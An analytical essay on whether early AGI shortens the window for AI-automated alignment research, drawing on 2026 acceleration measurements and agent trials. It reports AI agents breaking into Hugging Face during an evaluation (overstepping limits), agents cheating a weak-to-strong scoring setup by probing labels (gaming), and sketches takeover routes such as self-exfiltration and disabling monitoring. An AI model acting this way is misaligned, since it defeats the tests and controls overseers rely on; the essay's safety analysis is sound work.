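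On this view, premise 1 of the window argument is false, and only the years before AGI count. The arrival date then matters a great deal, but a moderate delay may not be enough. Twelve extra years of ordinary alignment research would help little if people need enhanced minds to solve the problem, and enhancement would probably take long enough to require a sustained worldwide pause in AI development.

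*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, argues the opposite. Developers might be able to run the equivalent of 10,000 of the most competent and trustworthy researchers at ten times human speed, which gives the 100,000 researcher-years a year used in the previous section. These systems would eventually have to align AI much smarter than themselves, but at first they would only have to align a system slightly more capable than they are, which is much the same problem people face now. If people can take that step, the systems might be able to take the next one.

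That argument depends heavily on AI systems that do research being trustworthy, and MIRI doubts that developers could make them trustworthy. The sweet spot partly avoids this problem, because people could use untrusted systems for research that can be checked by experiment while the systems are still too weak to take over. That would not help with conceptual work, which people can check against little except their own judgement. Carlsmith accepts that automated alignment research may not be viable, and that avoiding disaster would then take a great deal of capability restraint. But he thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on AI labour now, before anyone has seriously tried to use it.

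Experience so far cannot settle the disagreement. AI systems already help with alignment research, which counts against the strongest version of the claim that they will be useless. But according to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, existing tools are all at the lowest of four levels of automation, in which human-written programs partly automate a set of tasks. MIRI's doubts concern systems that could run the whole research process.

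### Evidence from 2026 on the dangerous side

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for developers, during a cybersecurity evaluation. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) reported that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released. Astra, the company's next flagship, was not among them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the incident and Astra's test results as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards at every stage of training.

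On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this means that, with suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against misuse.

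Neither event shows that AI has left the sweet spot. Breaking into computers is one part of disempowering humanity. A system attempting a takeover would also have to keep running where nobody could switch it off, obtain money and computing power, and withstand the response of governments that control armies and electricity supplies. After the Hugging Face intrusion, people traced the agents, and OpenAI was still able to pause some of its training. The Critical level also measures what a model can do with the right tools and access, while the definition of dangerous AI accounts for the safeguards that deny it those things.

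The safeguards are a concern, though, because many depend on computer security. Developers rely on it to stop a model from copying itself out of the company, using other people's computers or switching off the monitoring. As models get better at cyberattacks, the upper limit of the sweet spot falls unless defences improve as quickly. Most of the danger may also lie inside the companies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires protections during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its tests suggest the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. If so, the weak point was how the company ran its models internally, and AI systems would do most of the alignment research internally too.

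These dates also fit the worry that capabilities will arrive in an unhelpful order. Astra reached the top cyber level in the same week that OpenAI announced its automated research intern, which still falls well short of doing most of the research. On this one company's measures, a skill that matters for a takeover is further along than the skills that alignment research needs. The cyber skill is partly useful for defence, since the same model can find flaws for people to fix. But OpenAI acknowledged to Axios that limiting Astra's cyber abilities will block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to protect themselves, and hardening the world's software is one way to prolong the period when AI is useful for alignment but not yet dangerous.

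## How long the window lasts, and whether early AGI makes it shorter

Even if AI becomes useful for alignment research before it becomes dangerous, the window argument still requires premise 3, that the window's length does not depend on the year AGI arrives. This is the argument's most important premise. In the example where people could use half of the AI output, halving the window lowered the chance of success about three times as much as twelve extra early years raised it. If AGI in 2030 would bring a window half as long as AGI in 2045 would, the early date is considerably more dangerous, even though AI systems do most of the research in both cases.

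### A year by default

Cotra told 80,000 Hours that the default path might take about 12 months from the automation of AI R&D to an uncontrollable superintelligence that could easily take over the world. She based this on judgement rather than a model, and elsewhere in the interview she allowed for two years or even six. She reasons that once AI does the research, the progress people expected over the next ten, twenty or thirty years might take a year or two, or even six months. Ten years of progress in six months to a year would be a ten- to twentyfold speed-up.

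Her 12 months do not match the window exactly. They start when AI has fully or almost fully automated R&D at a leading company. AI might be able to do the more routine parts of alignment research some months earlier, which would open the window sooner, but for conceptual work it might open later. Her 12 months end with a system that could take over easily, and AI probably becomes dangerous before that.

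Her plan requires the period to last at least six months or a year, and her default of 12 months barely meets that condition. If AGI's early arrival cut the period to five months, the plan would fail by her standard, so anything that changes the speed of AI progress could affect whether it works.

### Fast progress and near thresholds

A timeline can be short because AI is improving quickly, or because AI needs only a little more improvement to reach AGI. These affect the window differently, and we can separate the two effects with a simple formula.

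METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, measures capability by the length of task an AI can complete, where length means the time a human expert would need. The longest task a model completes half the time is its time horizon. Suppose the window opens after the horizon has doubled D1 more times and closes after a further D2 doublings, and that each doubling takes a time d. Treat AGI as arriving when the window opens. Then

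time until AGI = D1·d

length of the window = D2·d.

Suppose AI can now do research tasks that take a person one hour, the window opens when it can do one-day tasks (8 hours), and it closes at one-year tasks (2,000 hours). Task length must then double three times before the window opens and about eight more times before it closes, since 2,000 is 250 times 8. Nobody knows at what task length AI becomes dangerous, so these thresholds are only examples.

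| Time per doubling | Window opens after | Window lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 21 months | 56 months |
| 4 months | 12 months | 32 months |
| 89 days | 9 months | 23 months |

Someone who moves from the top row to the bottom one because progress has sped up should expect AGI about a year sooner and a window less than half as long, which makes premise 3 false for that person. Someone who keeps the seven-month doubling but decides that AI can already do four-hour tasks should expect AGI in 7 months instead of 21, because only one doubling remains before the window opens. The window still lasts 56 months, so premise 3 is true in this case.

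Most forecasters are unsure about both quantities. If D1, D2 and d vary independently, and a share s of the spread in arrival dates (on a logarithmic scale) comes from d, the typical length of the window is proportional to the time until AGI raised to the power s. With s at one half, a person who expects a 12-month window if AGI is 15 years away should expect a window of about 5 months if AGI is 3 years away. With s at one quarter, they should expect 8 months.

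A loose definition of AGI can hide this. In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra observed that people with the shortest timelines, of a year or two, are disproportionately likely to be forecasting a milder kind of AGI. They seem to expect a long takeoff because they start counting from a less capable system. Applying the label earlier doesn't lengthen the window.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

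The formula assumes that d is constant, which becomes unlikely once AI helps to build its successors, because each generation then shortens the next doubling. If each doubling takes a fraction r of the time of the previous one, and the first doubling in the window takes d, eight doublings take

W = d·(1 − r^8)/(1 − r).

If d is four months, the window lasts 32 months with no speedup. It lasts 23 months if each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, 17 months at 20 per cent less, and about 13 at 30 per cent less. Cotra's default of a year therefore corresponds to a feedback loop that makes each doubling nearly a third shorter than the one before.

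A strong loop also makes it much harder to extend the window by improving safeguards. Better safeguards add doublings at the end of the window. If every doubling takes four months, two more add eight months. If each takes 30 per cent less time than the last, two more add only about 12 days, because AI is improving so quickly by then.

If AI development starts to accelerate before the window opens, the window lasts slightly longer when AGI requires less further improvement. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. A window that opens after one doubling lasts about 20 months, and one that opens after three lasts about 17, because AI has had more time to accelerate its own development by then. This effect favours short timelines only if they are short because AGI needs little further improvement.

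### How fast AI is improving

Part of the case for short timelines comes from the speed of AI progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave doubling times for METR's time horizon of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In January 2026, METR used a revised set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Both accounts show doubling times getting shorter, but the gap between their figures shows how much the estimate depends on the tasks and models included.

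The horizon has since become a poor guide to speed. In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, as she recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest at the time, about five hours. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. That interval allows for anything from almost no improvement to nearly four doublings in under three months.

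Cotra, who now works at METR, explained that the suite has few very long tasks, that METR often has to guess how long those would take a person, and that the best models already complete almost everything in it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, adds in its full title that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

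METR staff also measured progress from inside Anthropic, where they worked from 12 August to 29 October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said that a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

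The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes findings that scores on the index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to the use of AI in research, but thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

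If the 80 per cent figure is right, AI is adding about 0.8 years of progress to each calendar year at Anthropic. That is a feedback loop, but the speed-up is much smaller than the tenfold one Cotra has in mind. Anthropic's staff told METR that the gains come mainly from AI assisting researchers, although METR saw signs that AI systems working on their own will soon contribute more.

There are several reasons to doubt the estimate. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and so may exaggerate real improvement, and that the pace in 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported that other reasonable analyses give speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4.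 Anthropic's figure of 1.9 is higher either because its earlier scores understated its models, making the recent rise look too steep, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. If both figures are right, the length of the window probably still depends more on Anthropic's pace than on the industry's, because the window can close as soon as one company has a dangerous model.

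Employees' own estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that, in informal polls on the company's messaging system, those using the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered with little effort, and one person's gain does not carry over to a whole company, where work waits for experiments and other people.

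Evidence from everyday research is mixed. In November 2026 OpenAI published success rates for agents on its own research tasks. From March to October the rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. The length of task that agents could complete at least 23 per cent of the time therefore more than doubled in seven months. But agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and only 25 per cent of the time at writing the code that runs finished models.

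Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used the companies' internal data to argue that benchmarks overstate what AI can do. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can grade, and real research is messier. He found that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is compatible with the rise in success rates, since agents can complete long tasks some of the time well before they can do so reliably.

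If Naam's point holds and d is longer for real research than for benchmarks, the window opens later than the charts suggest and also lasts longer. But skills that are easy to grade, such as breaking into computers, could still develop at the faster benchmark pace.

### Whether anyone would notice in time

Cotra's condition also requires people to see the window coming, and the same measurements suggest this might be hard for outsiders. In the second half of 2026, Anthropic trained a series of models that it did not release, and these account for part of the measured acceleration. The system card for the released model Haiku 5.5 estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included the newer internal models. Mowshowitz noted that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed.

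In 2025 Cotra suggested that companies publish their best internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they release a product. She also wanted to know what share of the companies' code changes AI systems had both mostly written and mostly reviewed, because having people approve everything limits the speed of progress. She considered an observed rise in research productivity a late but very clear sign.

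METR's assessment came close to providing that sign, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up would help other developers go faster. If he is right, being open about how the window is approaching could shorten it.

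Outside findings can also take months to be published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its models of 15 July was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated R&D. It published the review on 5 November, almost four months later. A similar delay would use up nearly a third of a 12-month window and well over half of a six-month one. The public did pay attention once the findings were out. By late November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) was quoting a researcher at RAND, an American policy institute, who said that now is the time to prepare.

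Forecasters responded by predicting earlier dates. Mowshowitz thought a simple extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, he nonetheless put the chance at somewhat under 50 per cent that AI able to fully automate AI R&D would exist in 2027. He also reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, expects very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

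Many of these people shortened their timelines because they learned that AI is improving faster than they thought, which means they revised d in the formula. That revision implies that the window will open sooner and also be shorter.

### Whether an early arrival leaves less computing power in reserve

Some people believe early AGI would make the window longer. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that many people there thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest combination. One reason he gave was that short timelines make a slow takeoff more likely, because they leave less compute overhang (computing power already available that a new AI method could use at once).

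Chips become cheaper every year, and data and better designs accumulate. If developers build AGI early, they may need an enormous amount of hardware to train it and run a modest number of copies. They can then improve it only as quickly as they obtain more chips. If they build it much later, the same system might run on a small cluster, and its owner could immediately run a vast number of copies. That would push AI through several doublings almost at once. A jump covering four of the eight doublings in the example would halve the window.

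Altman also argued that coordination is easier when timelines are short. There are only a few leading companies, most of them are Western, and large training runs are easy to identify because they need so much computing power. If those companies agreed to go slowly once AI became capable enough to be dangerous, the window would be longer, but they may choose not to.

One objection to the overhang argument is that AGI would have a larger reserve of computing power to draw on if it arrived early, because AI companies have not reached the limit of what they can spend. If AGI arrives in the next few years, computing power will be expanding steeply, and much more hardware will come online during the window. METR saw no sign that limits on compute for training or for researchers' experiments would stop progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion.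 If AGI comes much later, spending may have levelled off, so that computing power grows only as fast as chips improve.

Another objection is that the overhang depends on why AGI is late. If governments banned large training runs for ten years, developers could use all the hardware accumulated in that time on the first model after the ban. If AGI takes ten more years because it is hard to build, developers will use every chip they can get in the meantime, and little surplus will accumulate. Altman's argument is therefore stronger as a case against a pause than as a reason to expect a longer window if AGI arrives in 2030 rather than 2045.

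The exception would be if AGI is late because it needs one important idea that nobody has had yet, and current methods can't turn more computing power into AGI without it. The later somebody has the idea, the more hardware will be available to use it, so a late arrival would make the takeoff faster, as Altman feared. METR's finding about Anthropic is some evidence against this. The recent acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, and it looks like an accumulation of many improvements, made more quickly with AI's help.

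### Why later takeoffs may be slower

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects the window to be shorter if AGI comes early. Its rough research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. The note gives two reasons why takeoff is probably slower when timelines are longer, though Forethought expressed limited confidence in the conclusions.

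AI can speed up its own development through several feedback loops. It can improve the software, meaning the algorithms and training methods. It can also design better chips, or help build and run the factories that make them. Improving software is quickest, because researchers can use a new training method as soon as they have tested it, while a chip factory takes years to build. AI will also probably automate the software loop first, since it needs no physical work.

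If software improvements alone can produce a runaway acceleration, takeoff comes early and is fast. If each software improvement makes the next one too hard to find, the acceleration dies down and takeoff has to wait until AI can also expand the supply of chips, which makes it later and slower. A late takeoff is therefore more likely to be slow and to depend on expanding chip production.

The other reason is that if improving AI is difficult and expensive, AGI takes longer to arrive, and the steps beyond it take longer too. In this case d is large, so D1·d and D2·d are both long.

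Forethought argues that if AI automates its own R&D by 2027, people will have only limited time to use controlled human-level AI before superintelligence exists. If the automation happens in 2045 instead, they may be able to use substantial amounts of human-level AI labour during the takeoff.

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, Cotra describes the same disagreement using a scenario in which AI automates all the intellectual work of science in 2028. On the fast view, AI then improves its own software until it is unfathomably superhuman within months, and technologies that would have taken people centuries follow within months, weeks or days. People outside the AI companies would see little change in physical technology before that. On the slow view, AI first has to automate the physical production of chips and robots. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years, but with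 visible signs along the way. Cotra held the date fixed to make the comparison, but noted that people who expect a slower takeoff should probably also expect AGI later.

The main uncertainty is whether the software feedback loop can sustain itself. METR found neither strong diminishing returns nor a clear bottleneck at Anthropic, which is some evidence for the fast view. But its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis, so outsiders cannot check it. Twelve months without a clear bottleneck also doesn't show that software alone could take AI through eight doublings.

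A weakness of Forethought's argument about feedback loops is that AI could still improve its own software in 2045, and would have far more chips to do it with. If this software loop is strong enough to run away in 2027, it would presumably run away in 2045 too, perhaps faster. Late AGI is evidence of a slow takeoff only to the extent that the delay suggests software progress is difficult. If AGI is late because of a war, a ban or one missing idea, the window might be as short as it would have been in 2027, or shorter.

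Most of the reasons for a late arrival involve difficulty, though. Time horizons have doubled fairly regularly since 2019, so if AGI is 20 years away, the natural explanation is that the doublings slow down or that many more of them are needed. Slower doublings would make the window longer, while needing more of them would leave it unchanged. A delay caused by a single missing idea would make the window shorter, but it fits that record less well. Early AGI therefore probably comes with a shorter window, and how much shorter depends on how much of the spread in people's forecasts comes from disagreement about the speed of progress.

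That amount can be large even if speed accounts for only half of the spread. In the earlier example where people could use half of the AI output, AGI in 15 years instead of 3 raised the chance of success by just 2 percentage points, because the window lasted a year in both cases. If the window lasts only about five months for the earlier date, the difference grows to about 10 points. Almost all of the increase comes from the AI labour lost when the window is shorter, so the importance of that labour, which the counterargument emphasises, is a reason to fear short timelines.

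## What AI systems have contributed to alignment research so far

The window may last only months, so anyone planning for it needs to know whether AI can already do enough alignment research for it to have started. In 2026 several groups tested this by giving agents real research problems and comparing the results with people's work. The agents did very well on problems with a numerical score, and badly on problems where they had to decide what counted as an answer.

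### Training known faults out of small models

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to remove ten alignment failures from language models. Each failure is a kind of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. For each one, they chose a small open model, with two to seven billion parameters, for the agents to repair.

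Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of published methods and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and described it in a short paper before testing it. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The rules barred agents from training on benchmark data or copying a stronger model's answers, and a monitor, also running Opus 4.8, enforced them by reading the agents' code.

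On each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before).

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark where 1 is perfect has closed half of the gap. The overall score was the geometric mean of this fraction across the benchmarks, so it is zero if the model fails to improve on even one. Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

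| Alignment failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a loophole in the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in documents or tool output | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
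| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
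| Sycophancy | Gives up a correct answer to agree with the user | 26% |

Each failure had its own benchmarks, and the models differed, so the table does not show which faults are hardest to fix in general.

The improvements also held outside the benchmarks the agents optimized. For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden, and the agents' top method beat the untrained model on it in all ten cases. The gains persisted when the methods were applied to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated adversarial conversations, the repaired models behaved better on almost every failure. The Petri test is the cleanest of the three because nobody had used its scores to choose the methods. When agents optimized against only one benchmark, the results did not carry over. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the repairs survive long further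 training on other tasks, which a commercial model would undergo.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. The recruits had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen's team implemented each idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. For each of the seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours.

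Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and saw each result. Because the scores were noisy, the best of the 150 was also probably partly luck. The scoring rule was especially hard on first attempts, since an idea got zero if it left any benchmark unimproved. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, another version of the paper with a narrower title, calls the human methods "one-shot" and notes that researchers at the leading companies might have done better.

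The result is stronger evidence about the agents' cost than about their ability. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours costs at most $960, excluding the chips they train on, which is less than one researcher's pay for an eight-hour day. At that price, researchers can routinely have agents try 150 ideas.

Agents also did about equally well with and without a human idea to start from, in a comparison by Chen and colleagues of 30 runs of each kind. But people had already chosen the failures, selected and validated the benchmarks, and written the papers that the agents read. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on work published in 2023. In a test on the same failure, removing the literature survey cut the share of the gap closed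 from 29 to 21 per cent, although this was a single run.

The experiment closest to the companies' plans was smaller and used a weaker model to help align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. It tested more than 50 sets of training data, and the best, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model's alignment score on Petri to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, which had received the full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

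This result warrants caution for two reasons. Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same Petri score that the team then reported, so this experiment lacked the check that made the main one convincing. The stronger model was also only two points ahead of Sonnet 5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the gap between an AI researcher and its successor could be much larger during a fast takeoff.

### Supervising a stronger model with a weaker one

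*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an earlier trial in 2026 that involved two members of the same team. Its subject is closer to the central problem of alignment, which is that people will eventually have to supervise AI more capable than they are. Researchers study this by having a small model stand in for the human supervisor. The small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the larger model to outperform the small one.

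Researchers tested methods for training a larger model with a weaker model as its teacher, and scored each method by how much of the performance gap it recovered. A score of 0 means the larger model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best score was 0.23 on data about which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, a total of 800 hours, and reached 0.97. The agents' work cost about $18,000.

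The high score overstates what the agents achieved, because they could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and were in effect using the test data in their search. Some agents also cheated in ways the authors had not predicted, such as changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose to work out the correct label.

The best method still worked when applied to mathematics and coding problems, but another successful one worked on mathematics and failed on code. The researchers also tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training systems, where it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they did not get the best out of the method, but they also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models used to discover them.

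In this trial the agents benefited from human direction. Nine agents given different broad lines of research improved faster than nine that chose their own, whose ideas soon converged on a few approaches. Chen and colleagues found no such benefit when they gave human ideas to Opus 4.8. The newer model may need less guidance, or solutions to the newer problems may have been easier to find, since published work already contained good methods for many of them.

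Both trials come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in showing that its models can do research. Both teams published their code, so outsiders can repeat the experiments.

### Open questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions without a score. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not look up the findings. An agent received one question and had to write its own paper. The original authors, who had spent months on the same problem, then graded it as conference reviewers would.

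One question, which is close to alignment research, was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far people can control them. Two co-authors of that paper at the UK AI Security Institute helped run the test. The other question was how to detect that a model for analysing tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own running costs, and computing power for experiments.

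Both papers failed. The one on personas scored 2 out of 6, and the one on tables scored 1, a strong rejection. The reviewers criticized poorly chosen data, conclusions that did not follow from the experiments, and unclear writing.

The agents were much better at engineering than at research. They surveyed the literature, fixed faults in rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents without help. Before the trial, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the original authors, but they dropped these after small, weak tests and settled for less ambitious ones. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to one method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budgets unused.

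The agents also could not make good use of criticism. They asked AI reviewers for comments on their drafts, and many of the comments matched what the human reviewers later said. Across fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended accepting a paper. The agents needed to start again with a better design, but they only added caveats and narrowed their claims.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them, which may have made their reviews harsher. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's agent software, and saw nearly all of the same failures. They plan to run the test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, so the finding could soon be out of date.

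Anthropic's August trial is a useful comparison because its agents also used Opus 4.8. The model beat experienced researchers' first ideas for reducing deception but could not produce an acceptable paper on personas. In the deception work it had a score after every attempt, while in the personas work it had to decide whether an approach was worth pursuing and when a question had been answered.

### What the companies report about their own research

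The trials cover only a few problems, so the companies' figures on everyday research are a useful addition. The companies produce these figures themselves, for AI R&D as a whole, and do not report separately how much alignment research AI does. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, said in its January 2026 report *When AI Builds AI* that the available evidence depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary disclosures. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety.

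OpenAI bases its claim to have an automated research intern on its own measurements. It says that by mid-August its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays of work for every workday of human labour in its research organization. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes this figure as a measure of how much work the company hands over, not of how many researchers the agents could replace, because running for three days is not the same as doing three days of a researcher's work.

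In the six months before the announcement, people also had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. If that was still true in October, when agents succeeded at 35 per cent of these tasks, they finished fewer than 18 per cent on their own. OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome, so its success rates omit much of the research whose results are hard to judge. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote, and people still set the priorities and chose which results to pursue.

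Anthropic published a similar measure eleven days later. Its prototype R&D Automation Index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" a task at AL4, doing most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. The share of Anthropic's AI R&D at this level rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, meaning that Claude did at least large parts of the work under close direction.

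No area of research that Anthropic measured had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AL5 would require an AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put it into use without human involvement. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records such as Slack messages. These records can show who carried out a task, but they show less reliably who had the idea for it. METR's outside assessment in November is consistent with the ratings. According to a summary by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish, in a statement printed by ETV Bharat, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

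Anthropic also reported that, in a sample week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of the computing power the company used for AI R&D and about 12 per cent of what it used for AI-driven R&D. In Cotra's pessimistic example, by comparison, safety receives 0.1 per cent of AI labour. Anthropic warned that computing power is an imperfect measure of effort, because safety research often needs less of it. One week at one company is also weak evidence of what would happen under competitive pressure during the window.

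### Whether the window has opened

AI is already good enough for some kinds of research. It can rerun other people's experiments, and Anthropic reported that models reproduced about 20 per cent of the papers in a standard test in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. It can also do the engineering for a research project and, when there is a reliable way to score the results, search for better methods more cheaply than people can.

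AI is much weaker at choosing questions and judging theories. According to gentic.news, Anthropic's June report compared the next steps that models and people chose during research sessions. The best model's choice was better than the human's 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. That is progress in judgement, but picking the next step in a project that someone has already designed is easier than recognizing that the project should start over, which the agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues failed to do. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the risk that errors in conceptual work go unnoticed.

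The window has therefore opened only for work that can be scored, and this opening matters less than the earlier example may suggest. In that example, half of the AI output was usable, and one year of the window produced as much as 51 years of work by the whole human field. By Leike's arithmetic, a year in which AI did only the scored work would be worth two ordinary early years if that work made up half of alignment research, and ten if it made up 90 per cent. Nobody has measured the real share.

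People can raise AI's share of the work by turning open problems into ones whose solutions can be scored. Wen and colleagues expect designing good measures to become the main bottleneck in alignment research, because agents can take over much of the proposing and testing. However, Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimize against when a failure is new or rare and nobody has built a benchmark for it. They add that some serious failures may appear only when an AI works on a task for days, so each test would take far longer than their 30-minute training runs. They worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capabilities.

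How many early years remain depends on how far the window has opened, and this evidence suggests that it has opened partway. The rejected papers and the need for human help on longer tasks are strong evidence that it has not fully opened. If it had, no early years would remain, and the arrival date could change the risk only by changing how long the window lasts. But agents also found better fixes than experienced researchers' first ideas, for under $1,000 in running costs, which suggests that AI systems are already more than better tools for researchers. If the window had not opened at all, every year until AI can do research independently would be an early year.

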